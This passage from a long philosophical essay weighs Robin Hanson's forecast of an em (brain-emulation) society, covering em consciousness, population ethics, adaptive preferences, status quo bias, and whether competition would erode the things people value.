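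The view that the loss grows with the time since copying fits the cases best, because it explains why nobody mourns a forgotten half-hour and why ending a copy after fifty years looks like killing. An employer who ran each spur for a week instead of two hours would end one eighty-fourth as many for the same amount of work. That is a great improvement if every ending is a death, but if the loss grows with time, each ending is worse and the change may not help at all.

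### Would anyone be there to feel it?

On the pleasure account, none of this matters if ems feel nothing. On Econlib, Caplan complained that Hanson only pretends to be neutral about whether ems feel anything, since his book treats them as people and has very little about biological humans. Hanson answered that he used words like "people" to keep the book readable, and that little happens to biological humans during the em era. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but when he says that trillions of ems with lives worth living sound good to him, he is assuming that ems can feel.

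Caplan set out his doubts in *Is It Really Conscious?*. We can't observe anyone else's feelings, so we have to infer them, and outward signs are often misleading. A diary describes thoughts and feelings in the first person, but nobody believes the diary has them. *War and Peace* expresses far more complex thoughts than a mouse does, yet we think only the mouse is conscious. A chess program responds to what we do, but we don't wonder whether it starts to feel when we raise the difficulty level. We also don't doubt that a monk who has taken a vow of silence is conscious. Caplan thinks people who infer that a machine feels because it acts as if it does have forgotten how often such behavior comes from things that feel nothing.

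These examples show that behaviour is weak evidence of a mind when we know that something else produces it. They are a weaker objection to the idea that ems are conscious, because a diary only reproduces what somebody said, whereas an emulation would reproduce the brain processes that made them say it. If those processes make the mouse conscious, a running model of them might be conscious too.

Caplan can reply that a model of a thing isn't the thing. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does add. The disagreement is about whether feeling is more like rain or addition, and nobody has settled that.

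Hanson's argument about swapped parts doesn't settle it either. If new parts send the same signals, you will say that you feel the same, but you would say so even if the feeling had gone, because the signals control what you say. Still, the feeling could disappear unnoticed only if it made no difference to what people say about it. That is hard to believe, so Hanson has the stronger case.

On Econlib, Hanson accuses Caplan of caring about which atoms a mind is made of, which is unfair. Caplan can say that he is confident other people are conscious because they are built as he is, and that he has much less evidence about a computer.

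If Caplan is right that ems feel nothing, then on the pleasure account they have no welfare. He says that giving up human welfare to make such machines better off would be "nonsense on stilts", and that preferring trillions of them and no humans to the present world could be the greatest moral error ever made. Ems may still have welfare on the preference account since, as Shulman and Bostrom note, a machine can have preferences, in the sense of goals that explain its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything. But on that definition a chess program has a preference for winning, and few people would feel that they had wronged it by switching it off halfway through a game.

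### Ten billion good lives or ten trillion modest ones

Suppose that ems do feel and that their lives are barely good. A life with a welfare of zero is neither better nor worse for the person who lives it than no life at all. World A has 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 80. World B has the same humans, just as well off, plus 10 trillion ems, each with a welfare of 1. World C has only the ems.

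| World | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total counting only welfare above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: humans only | 0.8 trillion | 80 | 0.78 trillion |
| B: humans and ems | 10.8 trillion | about 1.08 | about −9.2 trillion |
| C: ems only | 10 trillion | 1 | −10 trillion |

On the total view, B is the best world and A the worst, but A is by far the best by average welfare. The last column uses a critical level, here 2, which a new life's welfare must exceed to improve the world. An em with welfare 1 falls short by 1, so 10 trillion of them subtract 10 trillion, and only A has a positive value.

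Each way of ranking the worlds has a consequence that is hard to accept. If everybody lived in torment at minus 100, adding people at minus 90 would raise the average, yet few of us would call that an improvement. Under the critical level, a trillion miserable ems at minus 5 would count as minus 7 trillion, while 10 trillion ems whose lives are slightly good would count as minus 10 trillion. Anyone who uses this threshold would therefore have to choose to add the miserable ems.

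The total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population of 10 billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Here C is the larger population, and its total is more than twelve times A's. People who accept the conclusion say that we recoil because we picture misery, although a life at 1 is by definition good for the person who lives it. This reply corrects a real mistake, but it may not do much to defend the conclusion, because someone can picture the lives accurately and still think it would be dreadful to give up everything in A to have more of them.

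The figure of 1 is an assumption, and Hanson would probably put it higher. If ems had a welfare of 40, B's total welfare would be about 401 trillion, or about 381 trillion measured above the critical level of 2. Only its average welfare would still count against it. The objection from repugnance is therefore strongest if em lives are barely good. But in that case, the agony of a small minority can cancel out the good in all the other em lives. If 98 per cent of ems had a welfare of 1 and the other 2 per cent were at minus 49, the ems' total welfare would be zero.

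It is also unclear how to count ems. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, asks how many people there are if three processors run the same upload in perfect sync. If the answer is one, extra copies add nothing until their experiences differ. Most working ems would do different jobs, so they would still count separately. But if 10 trillion ems came from 1,000 people, each clan would have 10 billion members on average, and someone who values variety might think the last billion added less than the first.

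### Adding ems or replacing humans

Although B and C have similar totals, you can accept B without accepting the repugnant conclusion. Nobody in B is worse off than in A, and the 10 trillion ems have lives that are good for them. C lacks the 10 billion excellent lives. If C came about because the humans in A died, they lost those lives so that others could exist.

Hanson's forecast could fall somewhere between B and C, because humans who own nothing might starve. If 3 billion of the 10 billion humans starved, it would be the worst famine in history, but someone who looked only at totals would see a fall of about 2 per cent, from 10.8 trillion to 10.56 trillion.

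It is also hard to accept B on the total view without going further. Suppose a government could redistribute everything in B so that humans and ems all had a welfare of 1.1. The total would rise to about 11 trillion, the average would rise too, and everyone would be equal. Anyone who thinks that B is better than A, and that this equal world is better than B, has to prefer a world where everyone is at 1.1 to one where everyone is at 80. Parfit used steps like these to show how people who reject the repugnant conclusion can end up accepting it.

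The same problem could arise over the electricity supply. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of em life. Even if a month of human life is worth 80 times as much as a month of em life, the 120 em months are worth more in total, so someone who wants the greatest total value should give the ems the energy.

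To resist this, you have to think that existing people have claims that possible people lack. Yudkowsky argues for something like this because he thinks the universe is probably so large that nearly every possible person exists somewhere, so not creating someone here doesn't deprive them of existence. He would prefer a smaller population with high standards of living. Hanson objected in the comments that if everything possible happens anyway, it is hard to see how any choice could change the proportion of happy lives. Yudkowsky admitted that he was confused about the subject. Even without his cosmology, you can think that a promise to a living person outweighs a benefit to someone who might never exist.

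Uncertainty about whether ems feel anything makes replacement look worse to most people, but the total view can still favour it. If ems feel nothing, B is no better than A, and C is worth nothing. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that they feel and have lives at 1, the expected total in C is 1 trillion, which is more than the 0.8 trillion in A. Anyone maximising the expected total would replace humanity with ems if the chance that they felt was above 8 per cent. However, Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, says that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". If he is right, and their welfare is minus 1, the same 10 per cent chance gives an expected total of minus 1 trillion.

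### What evidence could settle

Some of this could be tested by experiment. Once ems exist, researchers could run copies of the same lawyer in twenty different moods, give each copy the same contract, and compare the results. If the cheerful copies caught the most errors, Bostrom's treadmill would become much less likely. Psychologists could start now by recording how people in demanding jobs feel from hour to hour and how good their work is. They would have to track the same people over time, because doing well at work can also make people cheerful.

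It is much less clear that anyone could test whether ems are conscious. If an emulation works as it should, it will say it feels pain exactly when the original person would have said so. Researchers might come to trust a theory of which brain processes produce feeling, and then check whether ems have them. But they would have tested that theory on living brains, and people like Caplan could doubt that it applies to anything else.

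No experiment could settle which account of welfare is right. Two people could agree on everything the tweaked lawyer feels, wants and knows, and one could still envy her while the other pitied her. We also couldn't measure whether a life at 1 makes the world better, or how many such lives would make up for the loss of one human being.

Even someone who can't answer these questions has a reason to want few ems at first. If their lives turn out to be good, people can make more later, but nobody can undo a trillion bad lives. Waiting would delay any good lives, though, and it is possible only if somebody can limit copying.

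## Whose values should judge: ours, theirs or neither?

Imagine an em lawyer who sincerely prefers work to family. Nobody threatened her or altered her mind. She turned down a household in virtual reality because she would rather draft contracts, and she thinks humans waste their evenings. Many humans would pity her. Before asking who is right, we have to decide whose values to judge by.

We could judge by the values people hold now. In practice we have to start with these, since they are the only values we have when we decide whether to allow uploading. But they don't give a single answer about the lawyer. Most people today value family, and many also think adults should decide for themselves whether to have one. They might accept her choice but dislike a world in which everyone makes it. Values also don't gain authority just by being current, because people in every earlier period could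 have claimed the same for theirs.

We could instead judge descendants by their own values. The lawyer thinks her life is going well, so by this standard it is. This standard stops us from condemning people merely for being unlike us, but it can't help us choose between futures. Suppose ems would rate their own world 8 out of 10 and a future without ems 3, while the humans in that other future would reverse those scores. Whichever future we bring about, its residents will say that we chose well, and they would probably say so even if they were servants whose owners had selected them for docility.

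Or we could look for a standard that applies to both sides, such as the principle that suffering is bad whoever suffers it. One way to find other such principles is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know which era they would live in. The lawyer's opinion would then be evidence about how good her life is, but she could be mistaken, and so could the humans who pity her. The verdict would still depend on which theory of welfare we use. Her life goes well if a good life means getting what you want, but perhaps less well if it requires close family.

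Whoever writes down a shared standard is likely to put the values of their own time into it. A medieval theologian would probably have included obedience to one's lord. This should make us distrust our own version, but it doesn't show that all versions are equally good, just as centuries of confident mistakes by doctors don't show that all treatments work equally well.

### What the history of values can show

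Hanson argues that each new era looked repugnant to the people before it. This mainly weakens the appeal to present values, because disgust is poor evidence of harm if people feel it at almost anything unfamiliar. Suppose nine in ten harmful changes disgust people, and so do eight in ten good ones. Someone who thought a change equally likely to be harmful or good should, on learning that it disgusts people, raise the chance of harm only to about 53 per cent.

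We can't conclude from the same history that the changes were improvements, because the people who look back on a change are mostly those it suited and their descendants. Many of the foragers who most hated farming, for example, presumably had few children to pass their views on to.

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, gives a fuller account of why values change. On a dig in a Greek village in 1982, he saw an old man ride past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey.

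Morris explains both the reply and his own shock by the way each society gets its energy. Foragers tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence, while farmers tend to value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People who burn fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. In his view, the source of energy limits how a society can organise itself, and each form of organisation rewards certain values. He suggests that philosophers who look for one perfect set of values are wasting their time, and that the values we hold dearest will probably stop being useful fairly soon. As he puts it, "each age gets the thought it needs". If that were all we could say about values, ems would develop values suited to their own society, and we would have no shared standard for criticising those values.

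In *The Evolution of Value Systems* (2017), the economist Alberto Bisin doubts that values are tied to the economy as closely as Morris argues. In one of Morris's tests, the share of a country's economy outside farming accounts for only about 24 per cent of the variation in how traditional or secular countries' values are. Most of the pattern comes from a few countries that still depend heavily on farming, while industrial countries differ widely from one another. Values may also help to change economies. For example, a taste for hard work, saving and invention may have helped England to industrialise. An em economy might therefore be compatible with several sets of values, which would leave people more choice than Morris's account suggests.

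Bisin also points out that selection doesn't guarantee good values. Farming arguably left people worse off than foraging had, partly because, as Morris himself explains, each family that farmed more intensively destroyed some habitat for wild plants and animals, which made foraging harder for everyone else. Copying lowers the em lawyers' wages in a similar way.

Other reviewers object to the slogan. Bayesian Investor, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), calls it about as reasonable as claiming that farming cultures needed the malnutrition that came with farming. A review with the same title in *The Humanist* suggests that the slogan may be a tautology. It is one if we count whatever values a society ends up with as the values it needed.

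Explaining where values come from also leaves open whether they are right. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, separates explaining why people hold moral beliefs from justifying why they should act on them. In a reply printed in Morris's book, she suggests that the farmers' respect for hierarchy was a distortion that arose once some people could amass power and property. Morris answers that farmers were too shrewd to be fooled for ten thousand years. But if societies that taught obedience outgrew or conquered those that didn't, farmers could have held these values sincerely, without anyone tricking them, even where the values did them harm.

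### When employers copy only the willing

Em employers could produce sincere agreement much faster, by copying only people who approve of em life. Almost all working ems would then say they approved, whether the life suited 60 per cent of people or only one in a thousand. If you could poll 1,000 randomly chosen people who had tried em life, before employers selected any of them, about 600 would approve in the first case and about one in the second.

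This doesn't make any particular em insincere. The lawyer may have loved work since childhood. Her case therefore differs from philosophers' usual examples of adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to fit their circumstances.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's wants have changed to fit its options, through a process it neither chose nor noticed. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training yourself to like what you can have. If the fox would want the grapes as soon as they hung lower, its indifference is weak evidence about the grapes. The lawyer passes this test, since she turned down a family when she could have had one. Selection changes which people exist without changing what any of them wants, so everyone in a society could pass Elster's test and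 their wants could still be no evidence of what most people would want.

Martha Nussbaum worries less about how a preference arose than about what the person is able to do. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for less than men earned, with no hope of promotion, and didn't complain. Nussbaum accepts that people sensibly give up some wishes, such as flying like a bird. She objects when they stop wanting, or never learn to want, things on her list of central human capabilities, which includes health, bodily safety, play, close relationships and some control over one's surroundings. She requires only that people have these opportunities, not that they use them, so someone with enough food may still choose to fast.

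On Nussbaum's view, the lawyer's choice is fine if she could stop work and start a family without being switched off. If her hardware would be switched off after a month without pay, her contentment would not excuse the arrangement, even though she would never have wanted to stop working. The case of the lawyer whose employer removed all her other interests is objectionable on both accounts, because her wants changed through a process outside her control and she can no longer take up most of what is on Nussbaum's list.

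Ems might also learn to approve of their lives. In a 2010 blog post reproduced in Panickssery's *Our Past*, Hanson suggests that the pressures that kept farmers in line might also help ems accept efficient lives, and that religious ems might more readily accept deletion when a better version of them came along. This would be much closer to the case of Elster's fox. If wealth weakens such pressures, as Hanson thinks, many farmers would probably have dropped their values if they had been richer.

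If we give little weight to what ems say in favour of their world, we should also be wary of our fondness for ours. Most of us approve of industrial life, but we grew up in it, and our schools prepared us for it.

### A small step towards the em society

People often prefer an arrangement simply because they already have it. Researchers asked two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable power than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2 per cent chose the service they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. Humans and ems might each prefer their own world for the same reason.

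Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this study as evidence of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They propose a way to detect it. Their main example is a treatment that raises intelligence, but you can try the test on a small move towards the em society, such as a slightly longer working week:

1. Pick something that can go up or down by small amounts. Here it is the working week, which we can take to be 40 hours.
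2. Ask whether 41 hours would be worse overall. Suppose you say yes, because people would see less of their families.
3. Ask whether 39 hours would be worse too. If you think 39 would be better, the test gives no reason to suspect you of bias. You simply think people already work too much.
4. If you think 39 would also be worse, you are claiming that the present week happens to be about right. Few of the possible lengths can be the best one, so you owe a reason for thinking that we have found it.

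Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of reason for keeping something such as intelligence at its present level. First, evolution may have suited us to that level, though it selects for offspring rather than good lives, and humans did not evolve working a 40-hour week. Second, the burden of switching may outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States went metric. Third, the change may be risky. Fourth, we may have no duty to create new people, or to turn ourselves into very different ones, even if those people would have better lives. They find none of these good enough to reject higher intelligence. The worry about risk looks stronger for working hours, because competition could turn one extra hour into many. The point about new people is also stronger for ems, most of whom would not otherwise exist.

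Bostrom and Ord add a second test to take account of such reasons. In it, a poison in the water slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment makes up the loss. Years later the poison disappears, so people become a little cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the poison.

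This double test gives different answers for different parts of em life. Suppose the poison had made people enjoy their work less. If its disappearance left them enjoying work slightly more than we do, most of us would be pleased, so a small step towards the ems' love of work looks good. Now suppose the poison had made people so devoted to their families that they neglected everything else, and a treatment had restored the balance. If the poison then disappeared, people would care a little less about their families than we do, and many of us would want to reverse the treatment. Someone with both reactions objects to what love of work might push out, rather than to enjoying work itself, and the test gives them no reason to think this objection is mere bias.

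Approving of one small step doesn't commit anyone to the em society. If the best working week is 45 hours, each extra hour up to 45 is an improvement and each hour beyond that makes things worse, so you could welcome the 41st hour and still reject the 72-hour week of a typical em. Bostrom and Ord say that their test tends to be less decisive for very large changes. They designed it for consequences and for things that vary by degrees, so it can't settle whether ending a spur is wrong. Clarke (2016) argues that the test's useful range is even narrower, and that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed.

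### Keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. The reversal test might seem to expose this bias as an error. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) quotes his remark that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not just for the amount of value in it. Parents would refuse to exchange their daughter for a slightly kinder and cleverer girl, and few people would accuse them of failing to compare the two properly. Cohen adds that we have to accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

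Cohen's view gives Scott Alexander a better defence of his values than saying that they are arbitrary but he will fight for them anyway. Someone could accept that em friendships would be deeper than ours and still want human families to continue, because those families already exist and are worth keeping.

But Cohen's bias helps opponents of the em society less than they might hope. It is a reason against replacing human life with em life, but hardly a reason against adding ems beside humans who go on living as before. A forager who loved the life of his band had the same reason to resist farming, and ems, once they existed, would have the same reason to keep clans that humans wanted to abolish. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes, the bias is not absolute, so a large enough gain, perhaps a trillion good lives, could outweigh it.

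How long the protection lasts depends on why we should keep existing things. The blog acknowledges that we wouldn't want a world in which we had even better relationships with completely different people, but suggests that this only shows how attachment distorts our preferences. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we should keep existing things because people become attached to what makes up their lives, and losing it hurts. On this account, the reason to keep human customs would weaken over time, because children who grew up among ems would not miss customs they had never known.

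*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) shows that people who care only about outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating a thing's historical significance as valuable in itself. On this view, the human family would have a value that no new em custom could match for a long time, even if no one still felt attached to it. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues instead that some features of a thing directly warrant keeping it, and claims that this avoids status quo bias altogether.

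### Progress or drift?

People who disagree about the lawyer may hold different moral theories. One might care about total welfare, while another might think existing families have a special claim on us. They could agree on every fact about ems and still disagree about whether a society of people like her would be better than ours.

But people who share a theory of the good life can still disagree about whether a change in values is progress or drift. Suppose two people think a good life is one you would choose with full information and real alternatives. One thinks ems have discovered that absorbing work is better than family life. The other thinks ems value work because poverty and selection left nobody who didn't. They disagree about what caused the change, so evidence could help resolve their disagreement.

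Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) presents a similar dispute as a dialogue about the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes the world's long shift towards liberal values as a sign that people are discovering moral truths. One character compares this shift to a change in fashion that didn't depend on anyone discovering the correct way to dress. Ornate clothing stopped marking people as important once industry let the middle class afford it, and plain clothing came into fashion. Growing wealth may have changed morals too, as Hanson argues.

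That is a good reply to anyone who treats the direction of change as proof of progress, but it doesn't show that the change was only drift. Wealth could also have let people act on things they already had reason to value. A parent who stops sending a child down a mine when wages rise may always have thought that doing so was wrong.

Researchers could test whether poverty keeps ems devoted to work by giving a few hundred of them enough money to run for fifty subjective years without working, while changing nothing in their minds. If most of them gradually took up families, music and long lunches, poverty had probably been sustaining their old values. If they went on drafting contracts, that would count against this explanation, but it could still reflect how employers had selected them. The experiment would therefore need a second group of ems, made from people whom nobody had chosen for their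 love of work. If these ems also came to prefer contracts after trying both kinds of life, humans who pity the lawyer would have a serious reason to reconsider.

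## Would competition remove what people value?

The em lawyer who would rather draft contracts than raise a family at least knows what she is turning down, but her successors may not. If employers keep copying whichever version of her produces the most contracts per dollar, later versions could lose interest in everything else and might eventually stop feeling anything, even if nobody wanted that to happen. This should also worry people who accept Hanson's case, because the grateful, sociable ems he describes might be a brief stage on the way to something much less like us.

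### Bostrom's two scenarios

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom described two ways competition could remove what people value. In the first, uploads gradually hand over their abilities to specialists. Suppose engineers learn to isolate the part of a mind that does arithmetic and connect it to other minds. An uploaded lawyer finds that renting this module costs less than running her own arithmetic, so she drops hers. Later she rents a language module to phrase her thoughts, and then an executive module that scans her goals and manages her affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so everyone has a reason to adopt the standard. An upload who insists on doing everything herself may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but she loses business to those who outsource.

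Competition may eventually leave an economy with nobody in it whose welfare matters. Bostrom notes that we don't think a company feels anything beyond what its employees feel, and we close it without regret once it serves nobody. Nor do we think a surgeon harms a small piece of brain by removing it to stop a patient's seizures. A future economy might consist entirely of things simpler than a person, such as single mental modules, and things more complex, such as vast colonies of modules. It could be more intelligent and richer than ours and still be "an uninhabited society". Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

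This scenario requires minds to be easy to split into separate modules, which they may not be. A maths module might have to fit the language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, so that bundles about the size of a human mind remained the most efficient. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no good reason to count on it. Our minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to other brains. Hanson's ems are mostly black boxes that nobody can splice together, so the outsourcing scenario would have to come after the era he describes.

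In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, philosophy, parenting and sport. If enjoying these things no longer helps minds to multiply, the most successful workers might do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Play and art might survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow, so it shows that its owner is healthy, and a good joke shows that its teller is quick-witted. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, much of the display in nature is for attracting mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. Second, there may be easier ways to prove one's qualities. Professional lenders look at bank statements, not at the applicant's watch, and an auditor might inspect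 an upload's mind. Third, some displays have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

Evolution's progress from microbes to creatures who write poetry is weak evidence for the optimistic view that it favours the things we value, because anyone able to consider the question will find a history like that behind them. If life died out before producing intelligence on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, people on the remaining planets would still look back on billions of years of apparent progress. Bostrom adds that even if this progress was nearly inevitable, it might not continue.

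### Would employers drug their ems?

Alexander, a psychiatrist writing on Slate Star Codex, thinks ems would soon lose most of their humanity. His forecast starts from drugs that already exist. Brain research is slow today partly because working on a living brain without killing the patient is hard, and partly because governments forbid much of it. Researchers working on ems could run a trial on thousands of copies of one person and use a saved file to restore any that died.

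Alexander's first example is stimulants, which help people concentrate but can be addictive and damage health. An em has no body to damage, and its employer could replace it with a backup if its mind went wrong. If engineers could limit the effect to certain parts of the brain and switch it off at will, Alexander sees no reason why employers wouldn't keep every worker on stimulants. If an em started to wonder about philosophy while drafting a contract, its employer would increase the dose rather than fire it.

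Alexander's other example is control over the brain's reward centres. A boss who also had this could produce workers who think only about the task and never want to think about anything else. Hanson quotes him as saying that these ems "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay and whinny." Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such ems and his empty economy of algorithms.

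In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships at work are useful. He also argues more generally that our habits of mind arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer who wants better workers would do better to repair and repurpose those habits than to throw them out. He doubts that Alexander would get more done on drugs that made him forget sex and stick to the immediate task.

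This is a reasonable reply for the early em era, the only period Hanson claims to cover. But a trait that survives only because it is useful could disappear once something cheaper does the same job.

| Trait | What an employer gets from it | Possible cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | An alert worker | Restarting a copy saved after a good night's sleep |
| Wandering thoughts | Someone notices an overlooked problem | A separate program that looks for such problems |
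| Friendship | Colleagues who trust each other | An auditor who inspects their minds |
| Jokes | Evidence of a quick mind | A direct test of speed |

Some of these substitutes might work badly. A restarted copy forgets what it learned that day, and an auditor who finds no plan to cheat today can't predict what a colleague will do when circumstances change. In that case friendship would remain useful at work, and employers would have a reason to keep friendly workers. But once people can redesign minds freely, engineers can keep improving the substitutes, and competition would preserve a trait in the table only as long as it worked better than its substitutes.

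A commenter on Hanson's reply explained why even small improvements would spread. Suppose researchers modify one em so that it does the same work with 10 per cent less computing, and it pays them 5 per cent of its wages. In the example of the em lawyers, running costs fall from $5,000 a year to $4,500, so the modified lawyer can live on a wage of about $4,740. Her copies multiply until the wage falls to that level, and the unmodified lawyers can no longer pay for their hardware. The researchers collect more than $100 million a year. The modification would spread in this way whether it removed a pointless delay from her thinking or her delight in the view of the sea.

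People could more easily prevent the loss if it came in one identifiable step. If they agreed that a particular change ended consciousness, for instance, they could forbid it. A blogger discussing Bostrom's worry finds it harder to deal with a long series of small losses, each of which looks like a good trade. You might give up a millionth of what you care about to get twice as much of the rest. If each trade removes 1 per cent of what remains, 100 trades leave you with 37 per cent of the original, and 500 leave you with less than 1 per cent.

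### How small costs add up

Even a modest taste for leisure could leave a lineage of ems with a much smaller share of resources in the long run. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources. The first reinvests all its growth in hardware and copies, so it doubles each period. The second spends a tenth of each period's growth on music and holidays, so it grows by a factor of 1.9. After n periods, the second has 0.95ⁿ times as much as the first. The table gives the second lineage's share of their combined resources, both in this case and if it spent only a hundredth of its growth and grew by a factor of 1.99.

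| Periods | Share if it spends a tenth | Share if it spends a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 37% | 49% |
| 24 | 23% | 47% |
| 50 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 500 | almost nothing | 8% |

If the economy doubles every month, Hanson's em era of a year or two contains at most about 24 doublings. A lineage that spends a tenth of its growth would still hold almost a quarter of the total at the end, and one that spends a hundredth would lose hardly any of its share. The em era may therefore be too short for such small differences to matter much, but they do matter if the same growth continues long afterwards.

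The second lineage doesn't become poor, either. After 50 periods it has grown about 87 trillion-fold. Like the small restrained city beside its huge neighbour, it would die out only if the first lineage used its greater strength to take what the second owns.

No population can keep doubling for ever, either. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than an unrestrained population of uploads can grow. Once the speed of expansion limits growth, a small disadvantage matters less. If two civilisations head in different directions and one moves 1 per cent more slowly, it still fills about 97 per cent as much space as the other, however long they keep going. But if they are neighbours, the faster one could eventually get round the slower one and take the territory beyond it.

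### Compete now, spend later

A lineage that loves music could avoid falling behind by waiting, so on this argument competition selects only against impatience. For 50 periods the lineage works as hard as its rival and buys no music, so it keeps half of everything instead of 7 per cent. Then it spends as much as it likes.

A 2022 post on whether values can escape competition sets out this argument and the reply that waiting works only if those who wait still want music at the end. A lineage that cares what its successors value has to check each new copy and avoid upgrades that might change its tastes, while one that is happy for any successor to prosper can copy itself freely and try strange new designs. The post compares the first lineage's caution to that of people who give to charity while young because they fear losing the wish to give, and of religious people who avoid learning things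 that might disturb their faith. Countries took a risk similar to the second lineage's when they founded colonies that later broke away. Some of those colonies became very powerful, and so extended the influence of the countries reckless enough to found them.

The growth example shows how reliably the waiting lineage would have to keep its taste for music. Suppose it doubles every period but 1 per cent of its members lose the taste each time. After 50 periods about 60 per cent still have it, and they hold 30 per cent of everything, compared with 7 per cent if they had paid for music all along. But if 5 per cent lose the taste each period, the group that still loves music grows by a factor of only 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. Its members end up with no more than if they had paid for music all along, and they have gone without it in the meantime. A typical em lives through about 83 years in a month-long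 period, so waiting would leave music lovers better off only if fewer than 5 per cent of them stopped caring about music over 83 years without any.

Ems could resist this in ways we can't. A music lover could save a copy of herself at the start and leave instructions to wake it when the competition is over. The stored copy's tastes would not change. But somebody would have to manage her property while she was switched off, and that manager would have been competing the whole time. After fifty doublings, he might see no reason to hand a fortune to someone who wants to spend it on string quartets. She could pay others to watch him, but if that used up a tenth of each period's growth, her lineage would again grow by a factor of 1.9 per period instead of 2.

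She also needs a safe moment to stop competing. If her neighbours are still arming themselves, a lineage that turns to music may soon lose everything. Bostrom considers whether advanced minds could avoid this by binding themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Rival coalitions would then bargain for members, and some minds that value leisure might get good terms from the eventual winner. Since nobody in the alliance could change sides, those terms would hold for ever. He regards this as a harmful and risky route, because many of those minds might not survive the war.

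The 2022 post gives at least a 30 per cent chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. As evidence, it points out that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members think. That is suggestive, but there are few such societies to compare, and the powerful ones have many other advantages. The post also argues that continuing competition wouldn't make our choices pointless, because it can lead to many different stable results, depending on where it starts. For example, animals still carry traits that have survived hundreds of millions of years of fierce competition. The post says AI will probably come before emulations, but it counts accurate emulations among the successors we could welcome, since they would start out with human values.

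### Minds that want only to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed these arguments in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He asked whether goodness can compete, and distinguished several problems that people often confuse.

Carlsmith thinks human workers can't compete in the long run, but he doesn't think human values have to disappear as a result. If a parent hires a guard to protect the children, the guard does the work, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Better workers could likewise serve human purposes after humans had stopped working. It may be difficult to get AI to pursue anything good, and the extra effort may put careful people at a disadvantage, but Carlsmith sets this technical problem aside to ask what would remain if somebody solved it.

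Competition can also leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because everybody has a reason to make a deal, and better technology may make deals easier to keep.

Carlsmith worries more about competitors whose values give them an advantage. Suppose someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people competes with a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them, so patience should work for either. But patience fails against what he calls "locust-like" values, the desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The paperclip machine wouldn't do that, because it wants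 the galaxy for paperclips. Others can't bargain with the locust either, because it likes the waste they want to avoid.

Carlsmith lists other possible advantages for bad or careless competitors. They may be willing to lie and steal, or to use methods that cause great suffering. They may have no frail humans to protect and may not care what their descendants value. Their ideas might spread more easily. Some might win just because they don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake.

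*Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) had already compared two neighbouring civilisations of this kind, one that wants rich, happy lives and one that wants only to spread. It is much more hopeful, because the happy civilisation can also expand at nearly the greatest possible speed and so should fall only slightly behind. This is a good answer if a civilisation can expand first and build good lives behind the frontier. It doesn't help much if burning everything on the way gives a real advantage in speed, and nobody yet knows whether it does.

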